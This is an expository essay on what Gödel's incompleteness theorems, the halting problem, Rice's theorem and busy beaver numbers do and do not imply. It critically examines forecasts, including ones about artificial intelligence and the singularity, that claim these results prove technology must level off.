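# What Gödel's theorems and the halting problem do and do not show about limits on future knowledge and technology

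## Impossibility theorems and the forecasts drawn from them

An impossibility theorem is a proof that no method of a stated kind can do a stated task. One of the oldest examples comes from ancient Greece, and the computer scientist Noson Yanofsky retells it in American Scientist (2016). The school of Pythagoras held that every number is a whole number or a ratio of two whole numbers, but Hippasus, a student of the school, showed that no such ratio equals the square root of two. The proof rules out only ratios. Anyone can draw a line whose length is the square root of two, because it is the diagonal of a square with sides of length one, and mathematicians later accepted numbers that are not ratios.

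The best-known impossibility theorems date from the 1930s. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of axioms rich enough for arithmetic can neither prove nor disprove some arithmetical statements. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing proved that no mechanical procedure can answer every question of a certain kind about computing machines. Complexity theory, which studies how much time and memory computations need, has since added lower bounds, which are proofs that no method can solve a given problem in fewer than a certain number of steps.

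People regularly argue from these results that science, technology, biology or artificial intelligence must level off, because mathematics turned out to have limits that no ingenuity can overcome. Whether this follows depends on exactly what the theorems rule out, and for what kind of method.

### Formal systems and Gödel's theorems

A formal system is a set of axioms (starting assumptions) and rules of proof precise enough for a machine to check every proof. A clerk who knows no mathematics could also check them, line by line. A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is complete if it proves or refutes every statement in its language. An inconsistent system is useless because ordinary logic lets one derive any statement from a contradiction.

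According to Gödel's first incompleteness theorem, every consistent formal system that can carry out a certain amount of elementary arithmetic is incomplete (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*). The language of such a system contains statements that the system can neither prove nor refute, which logicians call independent of the system. Gödel's proof shows how to construct one from the system's axioms and rules. According to the second incompleteness theorem, such a system cannot prove its own consistency.

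Popular accounts tend to leave out the theorem's conditions. Wolchover (2026), in *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*, writes that no formal system of mathematics can ever be complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is more careful about the arithmetic the theorem requires, noting that the theory of whole numbers with addition but no multiplication is complete, as is the elementary theory of Euclidean geometry. It also warns against reading the theorem as a proof that some truths are absolutely unprovable. Unprovability is always relative to a particular system. If an independent statement is added to the axioms, the enlarged system proves it in a single line. But the enlarged system has independent statements of its own, and this remains true however many axioms are added, as long as an algorithm can still identify them.

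Some arithmetical truths cannot be proved in Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory, the standard axiom system, which is more than enough for all ordinary mathematics. To prove them, mathematicians would have to adopt new axioms that they do not currently regard as beyond dispute.

### Turing machines and the halting problem

Gödel's 1931 proof dealt with one particular system and its close relatives. To prove something about every formal system, logicians needed an exact account of what a machine can check, which nobody had in 1931. Since antiquity they had worked with the informal notion of an algorithm as a procedure so fully specified that following it takes no judgement, as in long division.

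Turing (1936), in *On Computable Numbers, with an Application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, gave an exact definition of computation by comparing a person who calculates on paper to a simple machine. The machine has a finite number of internal conditions and a tape divided into squares, which it reads one at a time. The symbol on the square and the machine's current condition determine whether it writes or erases a symbol, whether it moves one square left or right, and which condition it enters next. Turing's first example has four conditions and prints 0 and 1 alternately forever. Turing contended that these few operations include everything people use in computing a number. The American logician Alonzo Church had just reached an equivalent definition by a different method, and a Turing machine with unlimited tape and time can compute anything that today's programming languages can.

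Turing also showed how to encode the rules of any machine as a whole number. The number for the machine that prints 0 and 1 has 47 digits. This encoding lets one machine take the description of another as its input. Turing designed a universal machine that reads the description of any other machine and does that machine's work, roughly as a computer runs a program.

Turing asked whether a machine could tell, for any given machine, whether it will go on printing figures forever, and he proved that no machine can. Textbooks now usually present this as the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. The answer is easy for a program that counts to ten and stops, or for one that just keeps adding one. It is harder for a program that tests the even numbers from 4 upwards and stops at the first that is not the sum of two primes. That program stops only if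 Goldbach's conjecture, that no such number exists, is false.

The halting problem is undecidable, which means that no single algorithm can correctly determine, in every case, whether a given machine halts on a given input. *Turing Machines and Understanding Computational Complexity* (2012) explains that the problem is undecidable even for one universal machine, since that machine can simulate all the others. The word "halting" does not occur in Turing's paper, but *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?* (2024) quotes several works that credit the theorem to that paper.

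### What a plateau is

A plateau, or ceiling, is a level of performance on a task that nobody can exceed. Tic-tac-toe has one. There are at most 362,880 orders in which to fill its nine squares, and checking them all, which takes a computer moments, shows that either player can always force at least a draw. No player can therefore do better than draw against an opponent who makes no mistakes. A child who has learned the right replies already plays at this ceiling, and a far more intelligent machine would also only draw against such an opponent.

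The ceiling in tic-tac-toe applies only to that game and that way of scoring it. Against careless opponents, a player who sets traps will win more games than one who merely avoids losing, so cleverness still helps. Nobody can work out from tic-tac-toe how strong a chess player can become.

The halting problem sets a different kind of limit. By Turing's theorem, any program that answers halting questions without error must leave at least one unanswered. Adding the correct answer for that case makes a better program, though someone has to find the answer first. Tic-tac-toe players can't improve once they play perfectly, whereas a program that answers halting questions can always be improved but will never answer them all correctly.

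### From *ignorabimus* to the singularity

The debate over permanent limits to knowledge is older than the theorems. In 1872 the Berlin physiologist Emil du Bois-Reymond gave a speech to the Society of German Natural Scientists and Physicians. Scientists were used to saying *ignoramus*, "we do not know", believing that under the right conditions they could know. Du Bois-Reymond told them to accept *ignorabimus*, "we shall never know", about the nature of matter and force and about how mental phenomena relate to their physical side. According to Smith's *David Hilbert's Radio Address*, the speech caused so much controversy that du Bois-Reymond gave another in 1880 to specify which questions it covered.

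David Hilbert, by 1900 the leading mathematician in Germany, rejected this view. In a lecture in Paris that year he declared that mathematics has no *ignorabimus*, because every definite problem must allow an exact settlement, either an answer or a proof that no solution is possible. In September 1930 he returned to the dispute at a meeting of the society where it had started, held in his home city of Königsberg. In a radio address soon afterwards, which Smith has translated, he went further and said that in his opinion there was no *ignorabimus* in natural science either. He ended with the slogan "We must know, We will know", which is now on his gravestone.

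Gödel had announced the first incompleteness theorem the day before Hilbert's speech, in a round-table discussion at another conference in Königsberg. The theorem ruled out the foundation that Hilbert had proposed for mathematics. Turing's paper ended another of Hilbert's hopes, that the *Entscheidungsproblem*, or decision problem, could be solved by finding a general procedure to tell whether any given formula of logic is provable. But by Hilbert's standard of 1900, Turing had still settled the problem, because a proof that no such procedure exists counts as an answer. Du Bois-Reymond had no such proof, and his questions were about matter and mind rather than the formal systems and machines that Gödel's and Turing's theorems cover.

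Present-day forecasts often combine the two by making a claim about the world, as du Bois-Reymond did, and basing it on a theorem. A common target is the technological singularity. *The Singularity has been postponed* (Quiggin, 2026) describes this as the claim that technological change is accelerating towards a point where artificial intelligence and biotechnology will fundamentally and almost instantaneously change what it means to be human. The term seems to go back to conversations between the mathematicians Stanislaw Ulam and John von Neumann, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil did much to popularise it. In July 2026 Sam Altman, who runs the AI company OpenAI, said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not ‘in the singularity’ with AI* (2026) disputes this.

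*Межа суперінтелекту* ("The limit of superintelligence"), published by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in September 2026, claims that Turing's work on the halting problem refutes the singularity, which it takes to be the idea that machines teaching themselves will end up solving every problem. The article passes on a report by RBC-Ukraine, which relied on the science site Futura. It begins with Turing's proof that no universal algorithm can tell in advance whether an arbitrary program will finish. It then argues that the same limit would apply to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with abilities as broad as a person's, because it would still be a computing system. According to the article, such a system could not examine an arbitrary task beforehand and guarantee that a solution exists, and its search might run for ever.

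In 1951 the mathematician Henry Rice proved that no universal algorithm can verify what other programs do, as opposed to how their code is written. According to the article, this means that nobody can build an AI that fully checks another AI and guarantees that it will behave safely in all conditions. The article's conclusion is that more computing power gives faster tools but never an all-knowing mind.

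Winston Ewert, a contributor to the book *Minding the Brain* (2023), reaches the same forecast by a different argument, reported in Mind Matters (2025). He also starts from the halting problem, and extends it to the principle that an algorithm can only create an algorithm less sophisticated than itself. If that is right, a program cannot keep producing better successors, and the runaway self-improvement that many people mean by the singularity never starts.

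### The argument in steps

Stripped of its particulars, the forecast runs as follows.

1. A theorem rules out a task: no method of a stated kind can do it in every case.
2. Some target, such as a machine, an organism or a science, falls under the theorem or resembles something that does.
3. A certain capability depends on the forbidden task.
4. So the capability levels off.

The InternetUA version runs from Turing's theorem, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, to the conclusion that artificial general intelligence could not solve every problem. The theorem supplies only the first step. Getting from there to a conclusion about the world takes two added claims, or bridge premises. One is that an AI system counts as an algorithm in Turing's sense, and the other is that a singularity would need a solution to the halting problem. Both need evidence of their own.

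The premise linking the capability to the task is open to considerable dispute. Turing's theorem concerns a method that handles all programs, always finishes and is never wrong, so a defender of the forecast has to show that the capability requires the task in that full form. If the singularity means that machines will solve every problem, the link to the halting problem is short. Quiggin describes it as a very fast and very large change in human life, which need not involve solving every problem, so the link in that case needs a longer argument. The analysis of tic-tac-toe also identifies the ceiling itself, a draw, whereas a forecast that a capability must level off somewhere leaves open whether that will happen next year or only at a level far above anything people now imagine.

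The claim that the target falls under the theorem, or resembles what does, can rest on three different supports: direct application, reduction and resemblance.

A theorem applies directly when the target is one of the things the theorem is about. A program that tests other programs for endless loops is an algorithm, so Turing's theorem covers it, and a proof-checking program with fixed axioms and enough arithmetic is a formal system in Gödel's sense. One has to check whether the target meets the theorem's definitions. Most difficulties in doing so come from idealisations, which are features of a mathematical model that the real system lacks. For instance, a Turing machine has an endless tape, but every computer ever built has a finite memory.

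A reduction translates one problem into another to show that the second is at least as hard as the first. American Scientist calls the technique piggybacking and compares it to climbing stairs. If four flights leave you out of breath, five will too, because you have to climb four of them first. Suppose a company wants a tool that can tell whether any given program will ever print the word "hello". To find out whether a program halts, the company could remove the program's printing instructions and add an instruction to print "hello" when it finishes. The altered program prints "hello" if and only if the original halts. The tool would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

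The translation has to run from the problem already known to be impossible to the new one. A translation in the reverse direction does not show that the new problem is impossible, because easy questions can also be translated into halting questions. For example, one can write a program that stops if a given number is even and loops for ever if it is odd, but telling even numbers from odd ones is still easy.

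An argument from resemblance infers, without any translation, that the target has the same limit as the systems in the theorem because it shares some striking feature with them, such as describing itself or working by fixed rules. How much support this gives depends on whether the shared feature produces the limit in the mathematical case. It is not always obvious which kind of support an author has in mind. One cannot tell whether Ewert's principle about algorithms and their offspring is a theorem with a proof by reduction or an extrapolation from the spirit of Turing's result without an exact definition of "sophisticated".

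*The Borderline*, a Telepolis essay on the limits of scientific knowledge, is unusually open about arguing by analogy. It treats a scientific answer as the output of something like a computer program, and asks how anyone could establish that a question about the real world, rather than about numbers, has no scientific answer. One way, it suggests, is to draw on the limits found in mathematics. Consistency would then mean that nature contains no true paradoxes, and completeness that every event has a cause. The essay comes down against such a limit, on the view that nature, unlike arithmetic, is both consistent and complete, because incompleteness comes from the infinite and nobody has ever encountered an actual infinity. Even the number of protons in the known universe, which the essay puts at 10<sup>80</sup>, is as far from infinity as 1 or 2.

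## How self-reference proves that some questions have no general method

The contradictions in the proofs come from self-reference. A program is text, so a program that works on text can work on its own code, just as a word counter can count the words in its own code. The Telepolis essay traces incompleteness to the infinite, which also matters, because for any finite list of programs someone could in principle store all the right answers in a table.

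### The halting problem

Suppose that someone has written a perfect tester called `halts`. Given the text of any program and an input for it, the tester always finishes. It returns "true" if the program would eventually stop on that input and "false" if it would run for ever. A programmer who had this tester could use it to write another program:

```
contrary(p):
    if halts(p, p) is true:
        loop for ever
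    else:
        stop
```

The program `contrary` takes the text of a program p, uses the tester to find out whether p would stop when given its own text as input, and then does the opposite. When `contrary` runs on its own text, it loops forever if the tester returns "true", meaning that this run will stop, and stops at once if the tester returns "false". The tester is wrong either way. Everything else in `contrary` is ordinary programming, so the perfect tester cannot exist.

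This is a diagonal argument, a method that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to compare infinite sets. The argument can be laid out as a table with a row for every program and a column for every program's text, where each entry records whether the row's program stops when given the column's text. `contrary` is designed to do the opposite of what each program does on its own text, so its row would differ from every row in the table. But `contrary` is also a program, so its row is in the table and would have to differ from itself.

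The proof does not depend on how the tester works, so it also covers methods nobody has thought of yet. It also shows where a real tester fails. Suppose a tester is never wrong but sometimes fails to finish, and we build `contrary` from it and run `contrary` on its own text. Either answer would be wrong, so the tester never returns one, and `contrary` waits forever. Anyone who knows that the tester is never wrong therefore knows that this run never stops, although the tester cannot report it.

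This proof is not in Turing's 1936 paper. According to *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, the logician Stephen Kleene gave the argument in 1952, and Martin Davis introduced the name "halting problem" in 1958. In a 1965 letter, the computer scientist Christopher Strachey claimed that Turing had told him of a proof for the halting problem itself (Paulson, 2022, *On Turing machines*).

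Turing's published proof concerned machines that are supposed to print digits forever. He imagined a tester that could identify the machines that do, and used it to design another machine. This machine goes through the descriptions of all machines, including its own, and copies one digit from each machine that passes the test. When it reaches its own description, it has to copy a digit that it has not yet produced, so it gets stuck.

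If a program stops, running it for long enough will show this. A machine can therefore list all the programs that stop by running the first program for one step, then the first two for two steps each, and so on, and noting each one that finishes. But no machine can list all the programs that never stop. If one could, anybody could find out whether a given program stops by running both listing machines and waiting for the program to appear on one of the lists, which would amount to a perfect tester. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the existence of sets that a machine can list but not decide is, at a very abstract level, the essence of Gödel's first theorem.

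### Rice's theorem

Programmers usually want to know more about a program than whether it stops. They may want to know whether it sorts lists correctly or ever prints a certain password. These are properties of what a program computes, meaning which outputs it gives for which inputs. According to Rice's theorem, no algorithm can correctly tell, for every program, whether it has a given property of this kind, unless the property is trivial, meaning that every program has it or none does.

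The proof is a reduction. Suppose a tool could always tell whether a program sorts lists correctly. To find out whether a program M stops on an input w, someone could take a sorting program that is known to work and build a new program around it that accepts a list, runs M on w, discards the result, and then sorts the list. If M stops on w, the new program sorts every list correctly. If M never stops on w, the new program never reaches the sorting step and returns nothing. The tool's answer about the new program would therefore show whether M stops on w. No general method can determine this for every program and input, so the tool cannot exist.

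The same construction works for every property that a program returning nothing would lack. If such a program has the property, such as never printing the password, we apply the argument to the opposite property, since a tool that can always determine whether a program has a property can also determine whether it lacks it. The University of Washington course handout *Rice's Theorem about Undecidability* uses the same two cases in its proof, but starts from the question of whether a machine accepts its input, which is closely related to the halting problem.

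The handout also notes that the theorem covers only questions about a program's input and output. A program's length is a property of its text and can be measured. One can also decide whether a program stops within a million steps on a given input by running it for that many steps. And a method can work on many programs without working on all of them. Rice (1953), in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, concluded that no general method can extract any information from a program about the set of values it produces, but added, "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions."

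Rice proved that even if we allow only programs that are certain to stop, there is no general method for answering questions about all of a program's outputs taken together. For example, if every loop in a program repeats a number of times set before the loop begins, the program returns an answer for every input. Yet no algorithm can tell, for every such program, whether the number 7 is among its outputs. Trying one input after another will eventually produce a 7 if there is one, but otherwise the search never ends.

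### From halting to incompleteness

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Rosser's Theorem via Turing machines*, presents Gödel's first theorem to students as a consequence of the halting problem, although Gödel's theorem came first. A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements. Suppose a sound system could settle every question of the form "does program M stop?". Because a machine can check proofs, it can go through all strings of symbols in order of length and pick out those that are proofs. To find out whether M stops, the machine would search until it found a proof that M stops or a proof that M runs forever. It would always find one, since the system settles every such question, and the conclusion would be true, since the system is sound. The search would then be a perfect halting tester, which cannot exist, so every sound system leaves some halting questions open.

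The argument also requires that a system of arithmetic can express halting questions. *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorem via Undecidability of the Halting Problem*, a university course handout, states that for any Turing machine and input, there is a formula that some whole number satisfies exactly when the machine accepts the input. The formula is built from addition, multiplication, comparison of size and the usual logical words. A run that ends is a finite series of snapshots of the tape, and one large whole number can encode the series. "The machine stops" then becomes "there is a number with certain arithmetical properties". This is why Gödel's theorem applies only to systems that can express enough arithmetic.

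Kirst and Peters (2023) point out that the short proof relies on soundness, which makes the result weaker than Gödel's original, and that it does not readily produce a particular sentence that the system can neither prove nor disprove.

### Gödel's own proof

In 1931, before the halting problem had been formulated, Gödel made a formal system express statements about its own proofs by turning symbols into numbers. *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* assigns 1 to the sign for zero, 3 to the sign S for "the next number after", 5 to "not", and so on. A string of signs becomes a product of prime numbers, with 2 raised to the number of the first sign, 3 to that of the second, 5 to that of the third, and so on. For example, the number one is written S0. Its signs have the numbers 3 and 1, so the string gets the number 2<sup>3</sup> × 3<sup>1</sup>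 = 24. Every whole number breaks up into primes in only one way, so anyone can work back from 24 to S0. The numbers grow quickly with the length of the string. The statement 0 = 0 takes sixteen signs when written out in full, and its number has 1,016 digits.

A proof is a finite series of formulas, so it gets a number too, and checking a proof becomes a calculation. The logician Richard Zach, in *Kurt Gödel, ‘Über formal unentscheidbare Sätze der Principia mathematica und verwandter Systeme’*, describes how Gödel built up 46 definitions, ending with "x is a proof of y" and "x is provable". For each of the first 45, a calculation that is sure to end gives the answer. The last requires searching infinitely many numbers for a proof. The search ends if it finds one but may otherwise go on forever, just as some programs never stop.

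We can list all the formulas with one blank for a number, such as "_ is even". The numbering lets the system express "the nth formula, with n in its blank, is not provable" as a formula with a blank for n. This formula is therefore in the list, at some position q. Writing q in its blank gives a sentence, G, which is true exactly when the qth formula, with q in its blank, is not provable. The qth formula with q in its blank is G itself, so G is true exactly when G is not provable.

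A sound system cannot prove G, because proving G would make it false. So G is unprovable and therefore true, which means the system cannot prove G's negation either. Writing a formula's own position in its blank corresponds to running `contrary` on its own text in the halting proof.

Popular accounts describe G as a sentence that says of itself that it is unprovable. Gödel explained in a footnote that this is not circular. G asserts that a definite formula, specified by its place in the list, is unprovable, and that formula only afterwards turns out to be G itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions against taking "says of itself" too literally, since the proof requires only that the system can prove that G is equivalent to "G is not provable". Written out, G is an enormously long statement about whole numbers.

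Gödel also remarked that reasoning about the system from outside decides the sentence that the system cannot decide. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose later used this observation to argue that human minds surpass machines. However, the outside reasoning assumes that the system is consistent.

### Rosser's improvement

Soundness is a stronger assumption than consistency, because a system can prove a false statement without contradicting itself. Suppose G is true but the system proves its negation. The system then proves that a proof of G exists, although none does. We can check each whole number in turn and verify that it does not encode a proof of G, but infinitely many numbers always remain unchecked, and no contradiction appears. In his full proof, Gödel excluded this case by assuming what he called ω-consistency (omega-consistency). An ω-consistent system never proves that some number has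 a property while also proving, for each number separately, that it lacks the property.

In 1936 the American logician J. Barkley Rosser showed that plain consistency is enough. He replaced G with a sentence R which, in Aaronson's informal version, states that for every proof of R in the system there is a shorter disproof. If the system proves R, it also proves that a disproof shorter than this proof exists. Only finitely many strings of symbols are that short, so one can check them all. If one of them is a disproof, the system has proved both R and its negation. If none is, the system can prove that by the same finite check, which contradicts what it already proved.

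Suppose instead that the system disproves R. Then it has proved that some proof of R has no shorter disproof. That proof can be no longer than the disproof the system already has, so a finite search again exposes a contradiction, whether or not it finds a proof of R. A consistent system can therefore neither prove nor disprove R.

Aaronson also gives a version for programs. A "consistent guesser" must answer yes if a machine accepts and no if it rejects. If the machine runs for ever, the guesser must still answer, but either answer is allowed. A small variation on `contrary` shows that no such guesser exists. A complete and consistent system would provide one, because a program could search for a proof or a disproof of "this machine accepts" and answer accordingly. The system might prove something false about a machine that runs for ever, but either answer is allowed in that case. Readers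 of the post pointed out that Kleene had published essentially this argument in a 1967 textbook.

### The second theorem

A program that searches for proofs about itself also leads to Gödel's second theorem. The web page *godel second incompleteness theorem by turing machines* gives an argument of this kind. Call the formal system F and consider the following program, which can refer to itself because a standard construction lets any program work with its own text:

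```
searcher():
    for each proof in F, from the shortest upwards:
        if it proves "searcher never stops":
            stop
```

If F proves that `searcher` never stops, `searcher` will find the proof and stop. The steps of that finite run can be written out as a proof in F that `searcher` stops, so F proves a contradiction and is inconsistent. So if F is consistent, `searcher` runs for ever and F cannot prove that it does.

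This reasoning is elementary enough to carry out inside F, so F proves "if F is consistent, `searcher` never stops". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove that `searcher` never stops, which a consistent F cannot do. Therefore no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency.

The mathematician John von Neumann, who had heard Gödel announce the first theorem in Königsberg, worked out the second himself and wrote to Gödel about it on 20 November 1930. Gödel had submitted his paper, which included the second theorem, three days earlier. The result was a serious blow to Hilbert, who wanted to prove mathematics consistent by elementary means that nobody could doubt. In 1928 he believed his collaborators already had such a proof for arithmetic. Zach recounts that letters between Gödel, von Neumann and Hilbert's collaborator Paul Bernays made it clear by January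 1931 that the proof must contain errors, which were soon found.

A system's consistency can still be proved using principles from outside the system. In 1936 the German logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that Peano arithmetic, the standard system for whole numbers, is consistent. He used a form of induction that extends beyond the whole numbers to a longer ordering. Gödel's theorem implies that Peano arithmetic cannot prove this principle. A proof of F's consistency inside F would not reassure anyone who doubted F, since an inconsistent system proves every statement, including its own consistency.

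### What the theorems require

With Rosser's improvement, the first theorem applies to any formal system that meets three conditions:

- The system is consistent.
- An algorithm can tell which statements are axioms, so that a machine can list all the system's proofs.
- The system contains enough arithmetic of whole numbers.

Gödel's first theorem needs very little arithmetic. Robinson arithmetic is enough, and it has only seven axioms, which give the basic rules for zero, "the next number", addition and multiplication. It lacks the principle of induction, which mathematicians use to prove that something holds for all whole numbers. The usual proofs of the second theorem need somewhat more. A system need not be about numbers, as long as one can translate Robinson arithmetic into it, as one can with set theory.

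If any of the conditions fails, a system can be complete. An inconsistent system is complete because it proves everything. Taking every true statement of arithmetic as an axiom gives a system that is consistent and complete but useless for finding anything out, since no machine could check whether a line in a supposed proof was an axiom.

More interesting systems are exempt from Gödel's first incompleteness theorem because they contain too little arithmetic. In 1929 Mojżesz Presburger proved that the theory of whole numbers with addition alone is complete and decidable, which means that an algorithm can determine whether any given statement in its language is provable. Completeness already guarantees such an algorithm, since one can list the theorems until the statement or its negation appears.

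Alfred Tarski published the same result for the real numbers in 1948, with both addition and multiplication. The real numbers include the whole numbers, but formulas in Tarski's language cannot distinguish the whole numbers from the rest, so they cannot use them to encode the run of a program. For example, the equation x<sup>2</sup> + y<sup>2</sup> = 3 has infinitely many real solutions, which form a circle, but no whole-number solutions. Tarski's algorithm can determine only whether it has real solutions. Adding the sine function to the language brings incompleteness back, because the function is zero at evenly spaced points, which can stand in for the whole numbers.

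| System | Condition that fails | Complete? | Can an algorithm tell what is provable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any inconsistent system | Consistency | Yes, it proves everything | Yes |
| All truths of arithmetic taken as axioms | Recognisable axioms | Yes | No |
| Presburger arithmetic | Enough arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| Tarski's theory of the real numbers | Enough arithmetic | Yes | Yes |
| Peano arithmetic | None | No | No |

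A theory can therefore be complete even if its subject is infinite and includes all of school geometry. Anyone who applies Gödel's theorem to another field has to show that the field's theory contains the arithmetic of whole numbers, and that the questions of interest depend on that arithmetic.

### Independent sentences and undecidable problems

Every suitable system has a sentence that it cannot settle. This does not mean that some sentence is beyond every system, just as everyone having a mother does not mean that one woman is everyone's mother. *Gödel's Theorem*, an online essay last updated in 2025, gives Goodstein's theorem as an example of a statement that one system cannot prove but another can. The theorem states that certain sequences of whole numbers, which at first grow enormously, eventually come down to zero. Reuben Goodstein proved it in 1944 using infinite sets, and in 1982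 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that Peano arithmetic cannot prove it.

If a sentence is independent of a formal system F, either it or its negation can be added to F as an axiom without causing a contradiction. Zach, in his review *T. Franzén. Gödel's Theorem. An Incomplete Guide to its Use and Abuse*, mentions that people mistakenly conclude from this that mathematics has split into rival systems of equal standing. For Gödel's own examples, the choice is not arbitrary. If F is consistent, the axiom "F is inconsistent" is false, because it asserts that a contradiction can be proved in F. Anyone who trusts F has a good reason to add "F is consistent" instead. The enlarged system has its own Gödel sentence, and the same reason supports adding that one.

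Logicians call a sentence "undecidable" if a given system neither proves nor refutes it, and they call a problem "undecidable" if no algorithm solves all its cases. Quanta Magazine's *How Gödel's Proof Works* (2020) conflates the two meanings when it lists the continuum hypothesis and the halting problem as undecidable questions of the same kind. The continuum hypothesis is a single statement that the standard axioms neither prove nor refute, whereas the halting problem is an infinite family of questions, and Turing proved only that no single algorithm answers them all.

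A single yes-or-no question can never be undecidable in Turing's sense. The program from earlier that looks for a counterexample to Goldbach's conjecture either stops or runs forever, so one of two trivial algorithms is right: the one that prints "it stops" or the one that prints "it never stops". Nobody yet knows which, but Turing's theorem gives no reason to think that mathematicians will never find out.

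The two senses are nonetheless connected. If a sound system F could prove, for each program that runs for ever, that it does so, a machine could list all such programs, which is impossible. Some programs therefore run for ever without F being able to prove it, and research on "busy beaver" machines has found quite small ones. Mathematicians need stronger axioms to settle more of these cases, and no algorithm can supply true axioms that settle them all.

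### New axioms and the continuum hypothesis

Gödel thought mathematics could still advance despite his theorems. In a 1947 essay, he argued that mathematicians could keep discovering new axioms for set theory. Some might turn out to be as compelling as the old ones once people understood the concept of a set better. Others might be accepted for their consequences, much as a physical theory is, if they solved many problems and simplified known proofs.

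His main candidates were axioms asserting that extremely large infinite sets exist, which set theorists now call large cardinal axioms. Zermelo–Fraenkel set theory cannot prove that such sets exist. The new axioms imply that the theory is consistent, so they settle its Gödel sentence, and mathematicians have used them to solve other problems. For decades mathematicians had asked whether every set of real numbers in a certain broad class, the projective sets, has a well-defined length. The standard axioms do not decide this. In the late 1980s Hugh Woodin, Donald Martin and John Steel showed that every projective set does have one if certain large cardinals exist. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many set theorists find these axioms plausible, though they are more controversial than the methods behind a result such as Goodstein's.

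The continuum hypothesis has been much harder to settle. Cantor proved that there are more real numbers than whole numbers, in the sense that any attempt to pair them off leaves some real numbers unpaired. The hypothesis is that no infinite set has a size between these two. In 1940 Gödel showed that the standard axioms cannot refute it. He described a universe that contains only sets built up in stages from definitions, where both the axioms and the hypothesis hold. In 1963 Paul Cohen showed that the axioms cannot prove it either. He found a way to add so many new real numbers to a universe of sets that the hypothesis fails while the axioms still hold. Both results assume that the standard axioms are consistent.

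Neither proof constructs a sentence about its own provability. Anyone who believes that a system is consistent has a reason to accept its Gödel sentence as true, but there is no comparable reason to accept the continuum hypothesis or its negation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether the hypothesis has a truth value at all.

The usual large cardinal axioms do not settle the continuum hypothesis, because Cohen's method works just as well when large cardinals exist, as Azriel Lévy and Robert Solovay showed in 1967. Bischoff (2026), in *How the mathematician Gödel proved that not everything can be proven*, correctly writes that mathematicians will never get to the bottom of the question without extending the foundations. Some extensions already answer it. The axiom that Gödel's universe of 1940 contains every set makes the hypothesis true, and another axiom, Martin's Maximum,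 makes it false. Mathematicians have not agreed on a reason to prefer one of these axioms.

Gödel suspected that the continuum hypothesis is false. In 1970 he drafted an argument, based on new axioms, that exactly one infinite size lies between the size of the whole numbers and the size of the real numbers, but it contained a mistake and he withdrew it.

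## How much of mathematics and programming these limits touch

The continuum hypothesis concerns infinite sets that play no part in ordinary calculation. Halting questions are more concrete, and mathematicians can use them to measure how complicated a program has to be before a given set of axioms can't determine its behaviour. The measure comes from a game that Tibor Radó introduced in 1962.

### The busy beaver function

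Some Turing machines that have n internal states and use only the symbols 0 and 1 eventually stop when started on a tape full of zeros, and others run for ever. The busy beaver number BB(n) is the largest number of steps taken by any of the machines that stop.

No program can compute BB(n) for every n, as *Determination of the fifth Busy Beaver value* (Blanchard, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) explains. Anyone who knows BB(5) can find out whether any five-state machine stops by running it for that many steps, because a machine still running after that will never stop. A program that computed BB(n), or even just an upper limit for it, for every n would therefore solve the halting problem.

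BB(n) outgrows every function that a program can compute. If f is such a function, a machine can calculate f(n) using a fixed number of states for the calculation, plus about as many states as n has binary digits to write n on its tape. For large n this total is less than n, and enough states are left over to make the machine count up to f(n) before it stops. The machine then runs for more than f(n) steps, so BB(n) is larger than f(n).

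The first five values are 1, 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870. Experts were twice too pessimistic about finding the next one. In 1963 Radó saw no evidence that any known approach would yield BB(3), and wrote of four states that "the situation seems to be entirely hopeless at present". Radó and Shen Lin later proved that BB(3) is 21, and Allen Brady published a proof for four states in 1983. In 1990 Brady predicted of the five-state value, "It will never be proved". Blanchard and colleagues have since proved it, in a paper that opens with both quotations.

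Turing's theorem supported neither forecast, because it rules out a single method that works for every n, and Radó and Brady were writing about individual cases.

### How BB(5) fell and why BB(6) has not

In 1989 Heiner Marxen and Jürgen Buntrock found the five-state machine that runs for 47,176,870 steps before stopping. The hard part was showing that no other five-state machine stops later, which meant proving that every machine still running at that point runs for ever. In 2022 Tristan Stérin set up a website, bbchallenge.org, where anyone could help with the proof, and hundreds of people did, most of them without an academic post.

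There are 16,679,880,978,201 five-state machines. The collaborators reduced them to 181,385,789 by filling in a machine's instructions only when the machine first needed them, so that machines differing only in instructions they never use count as one. They then ran a series of "deciders" on each remaining machine, programs that each recognise some kinds of endless behaviour. Most deciders look for a set of tape configurations that the machine enters and can never leave, and in which it never stops. No decider can work on all machines, so the collaborators had to devise ones that handled large families of them.

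All the deciders failed on thirteen machines, which needed individual proofs. One of them settles into a repeating pattern only after more than 5.41 × 10<sup>51</sup> steps. In 2024 a contributor known as mxdys released the complete argument in a form that Coq, a program for checking proofs, could verify.

In June 2025 mxdys found a six-state machine that stops after more than 10↑↑10↑↑10↑↑8 steps, according to BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)*. The double arrow means a tower of powers, so 10↑↑3 is 10 to the power of 10<sup>10</sup>. The 10↑↑8 at the right of the bound is a tower of eight tens. Its value is the height of a second tower of tens, whose value is the height of a third. No computer could follow such a run step by step, so researchers have to prove rules that skip over vast stretches of it.

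Another six-state machine, called Antihydra, presents a harder obstacle. It starts with the number 8 and repeatedly multiplies by one and a half, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60, 90, 135 and so on. It stops if there are ever more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones so far. If odd and even numbers turn up about as often as heads and tails, this becomes less and less likely as the sequence goes on, so Antihydra almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody knows how to prove it. The problem resembles the Collatz conjecture, an old and unsolved question about what happens when one repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd.

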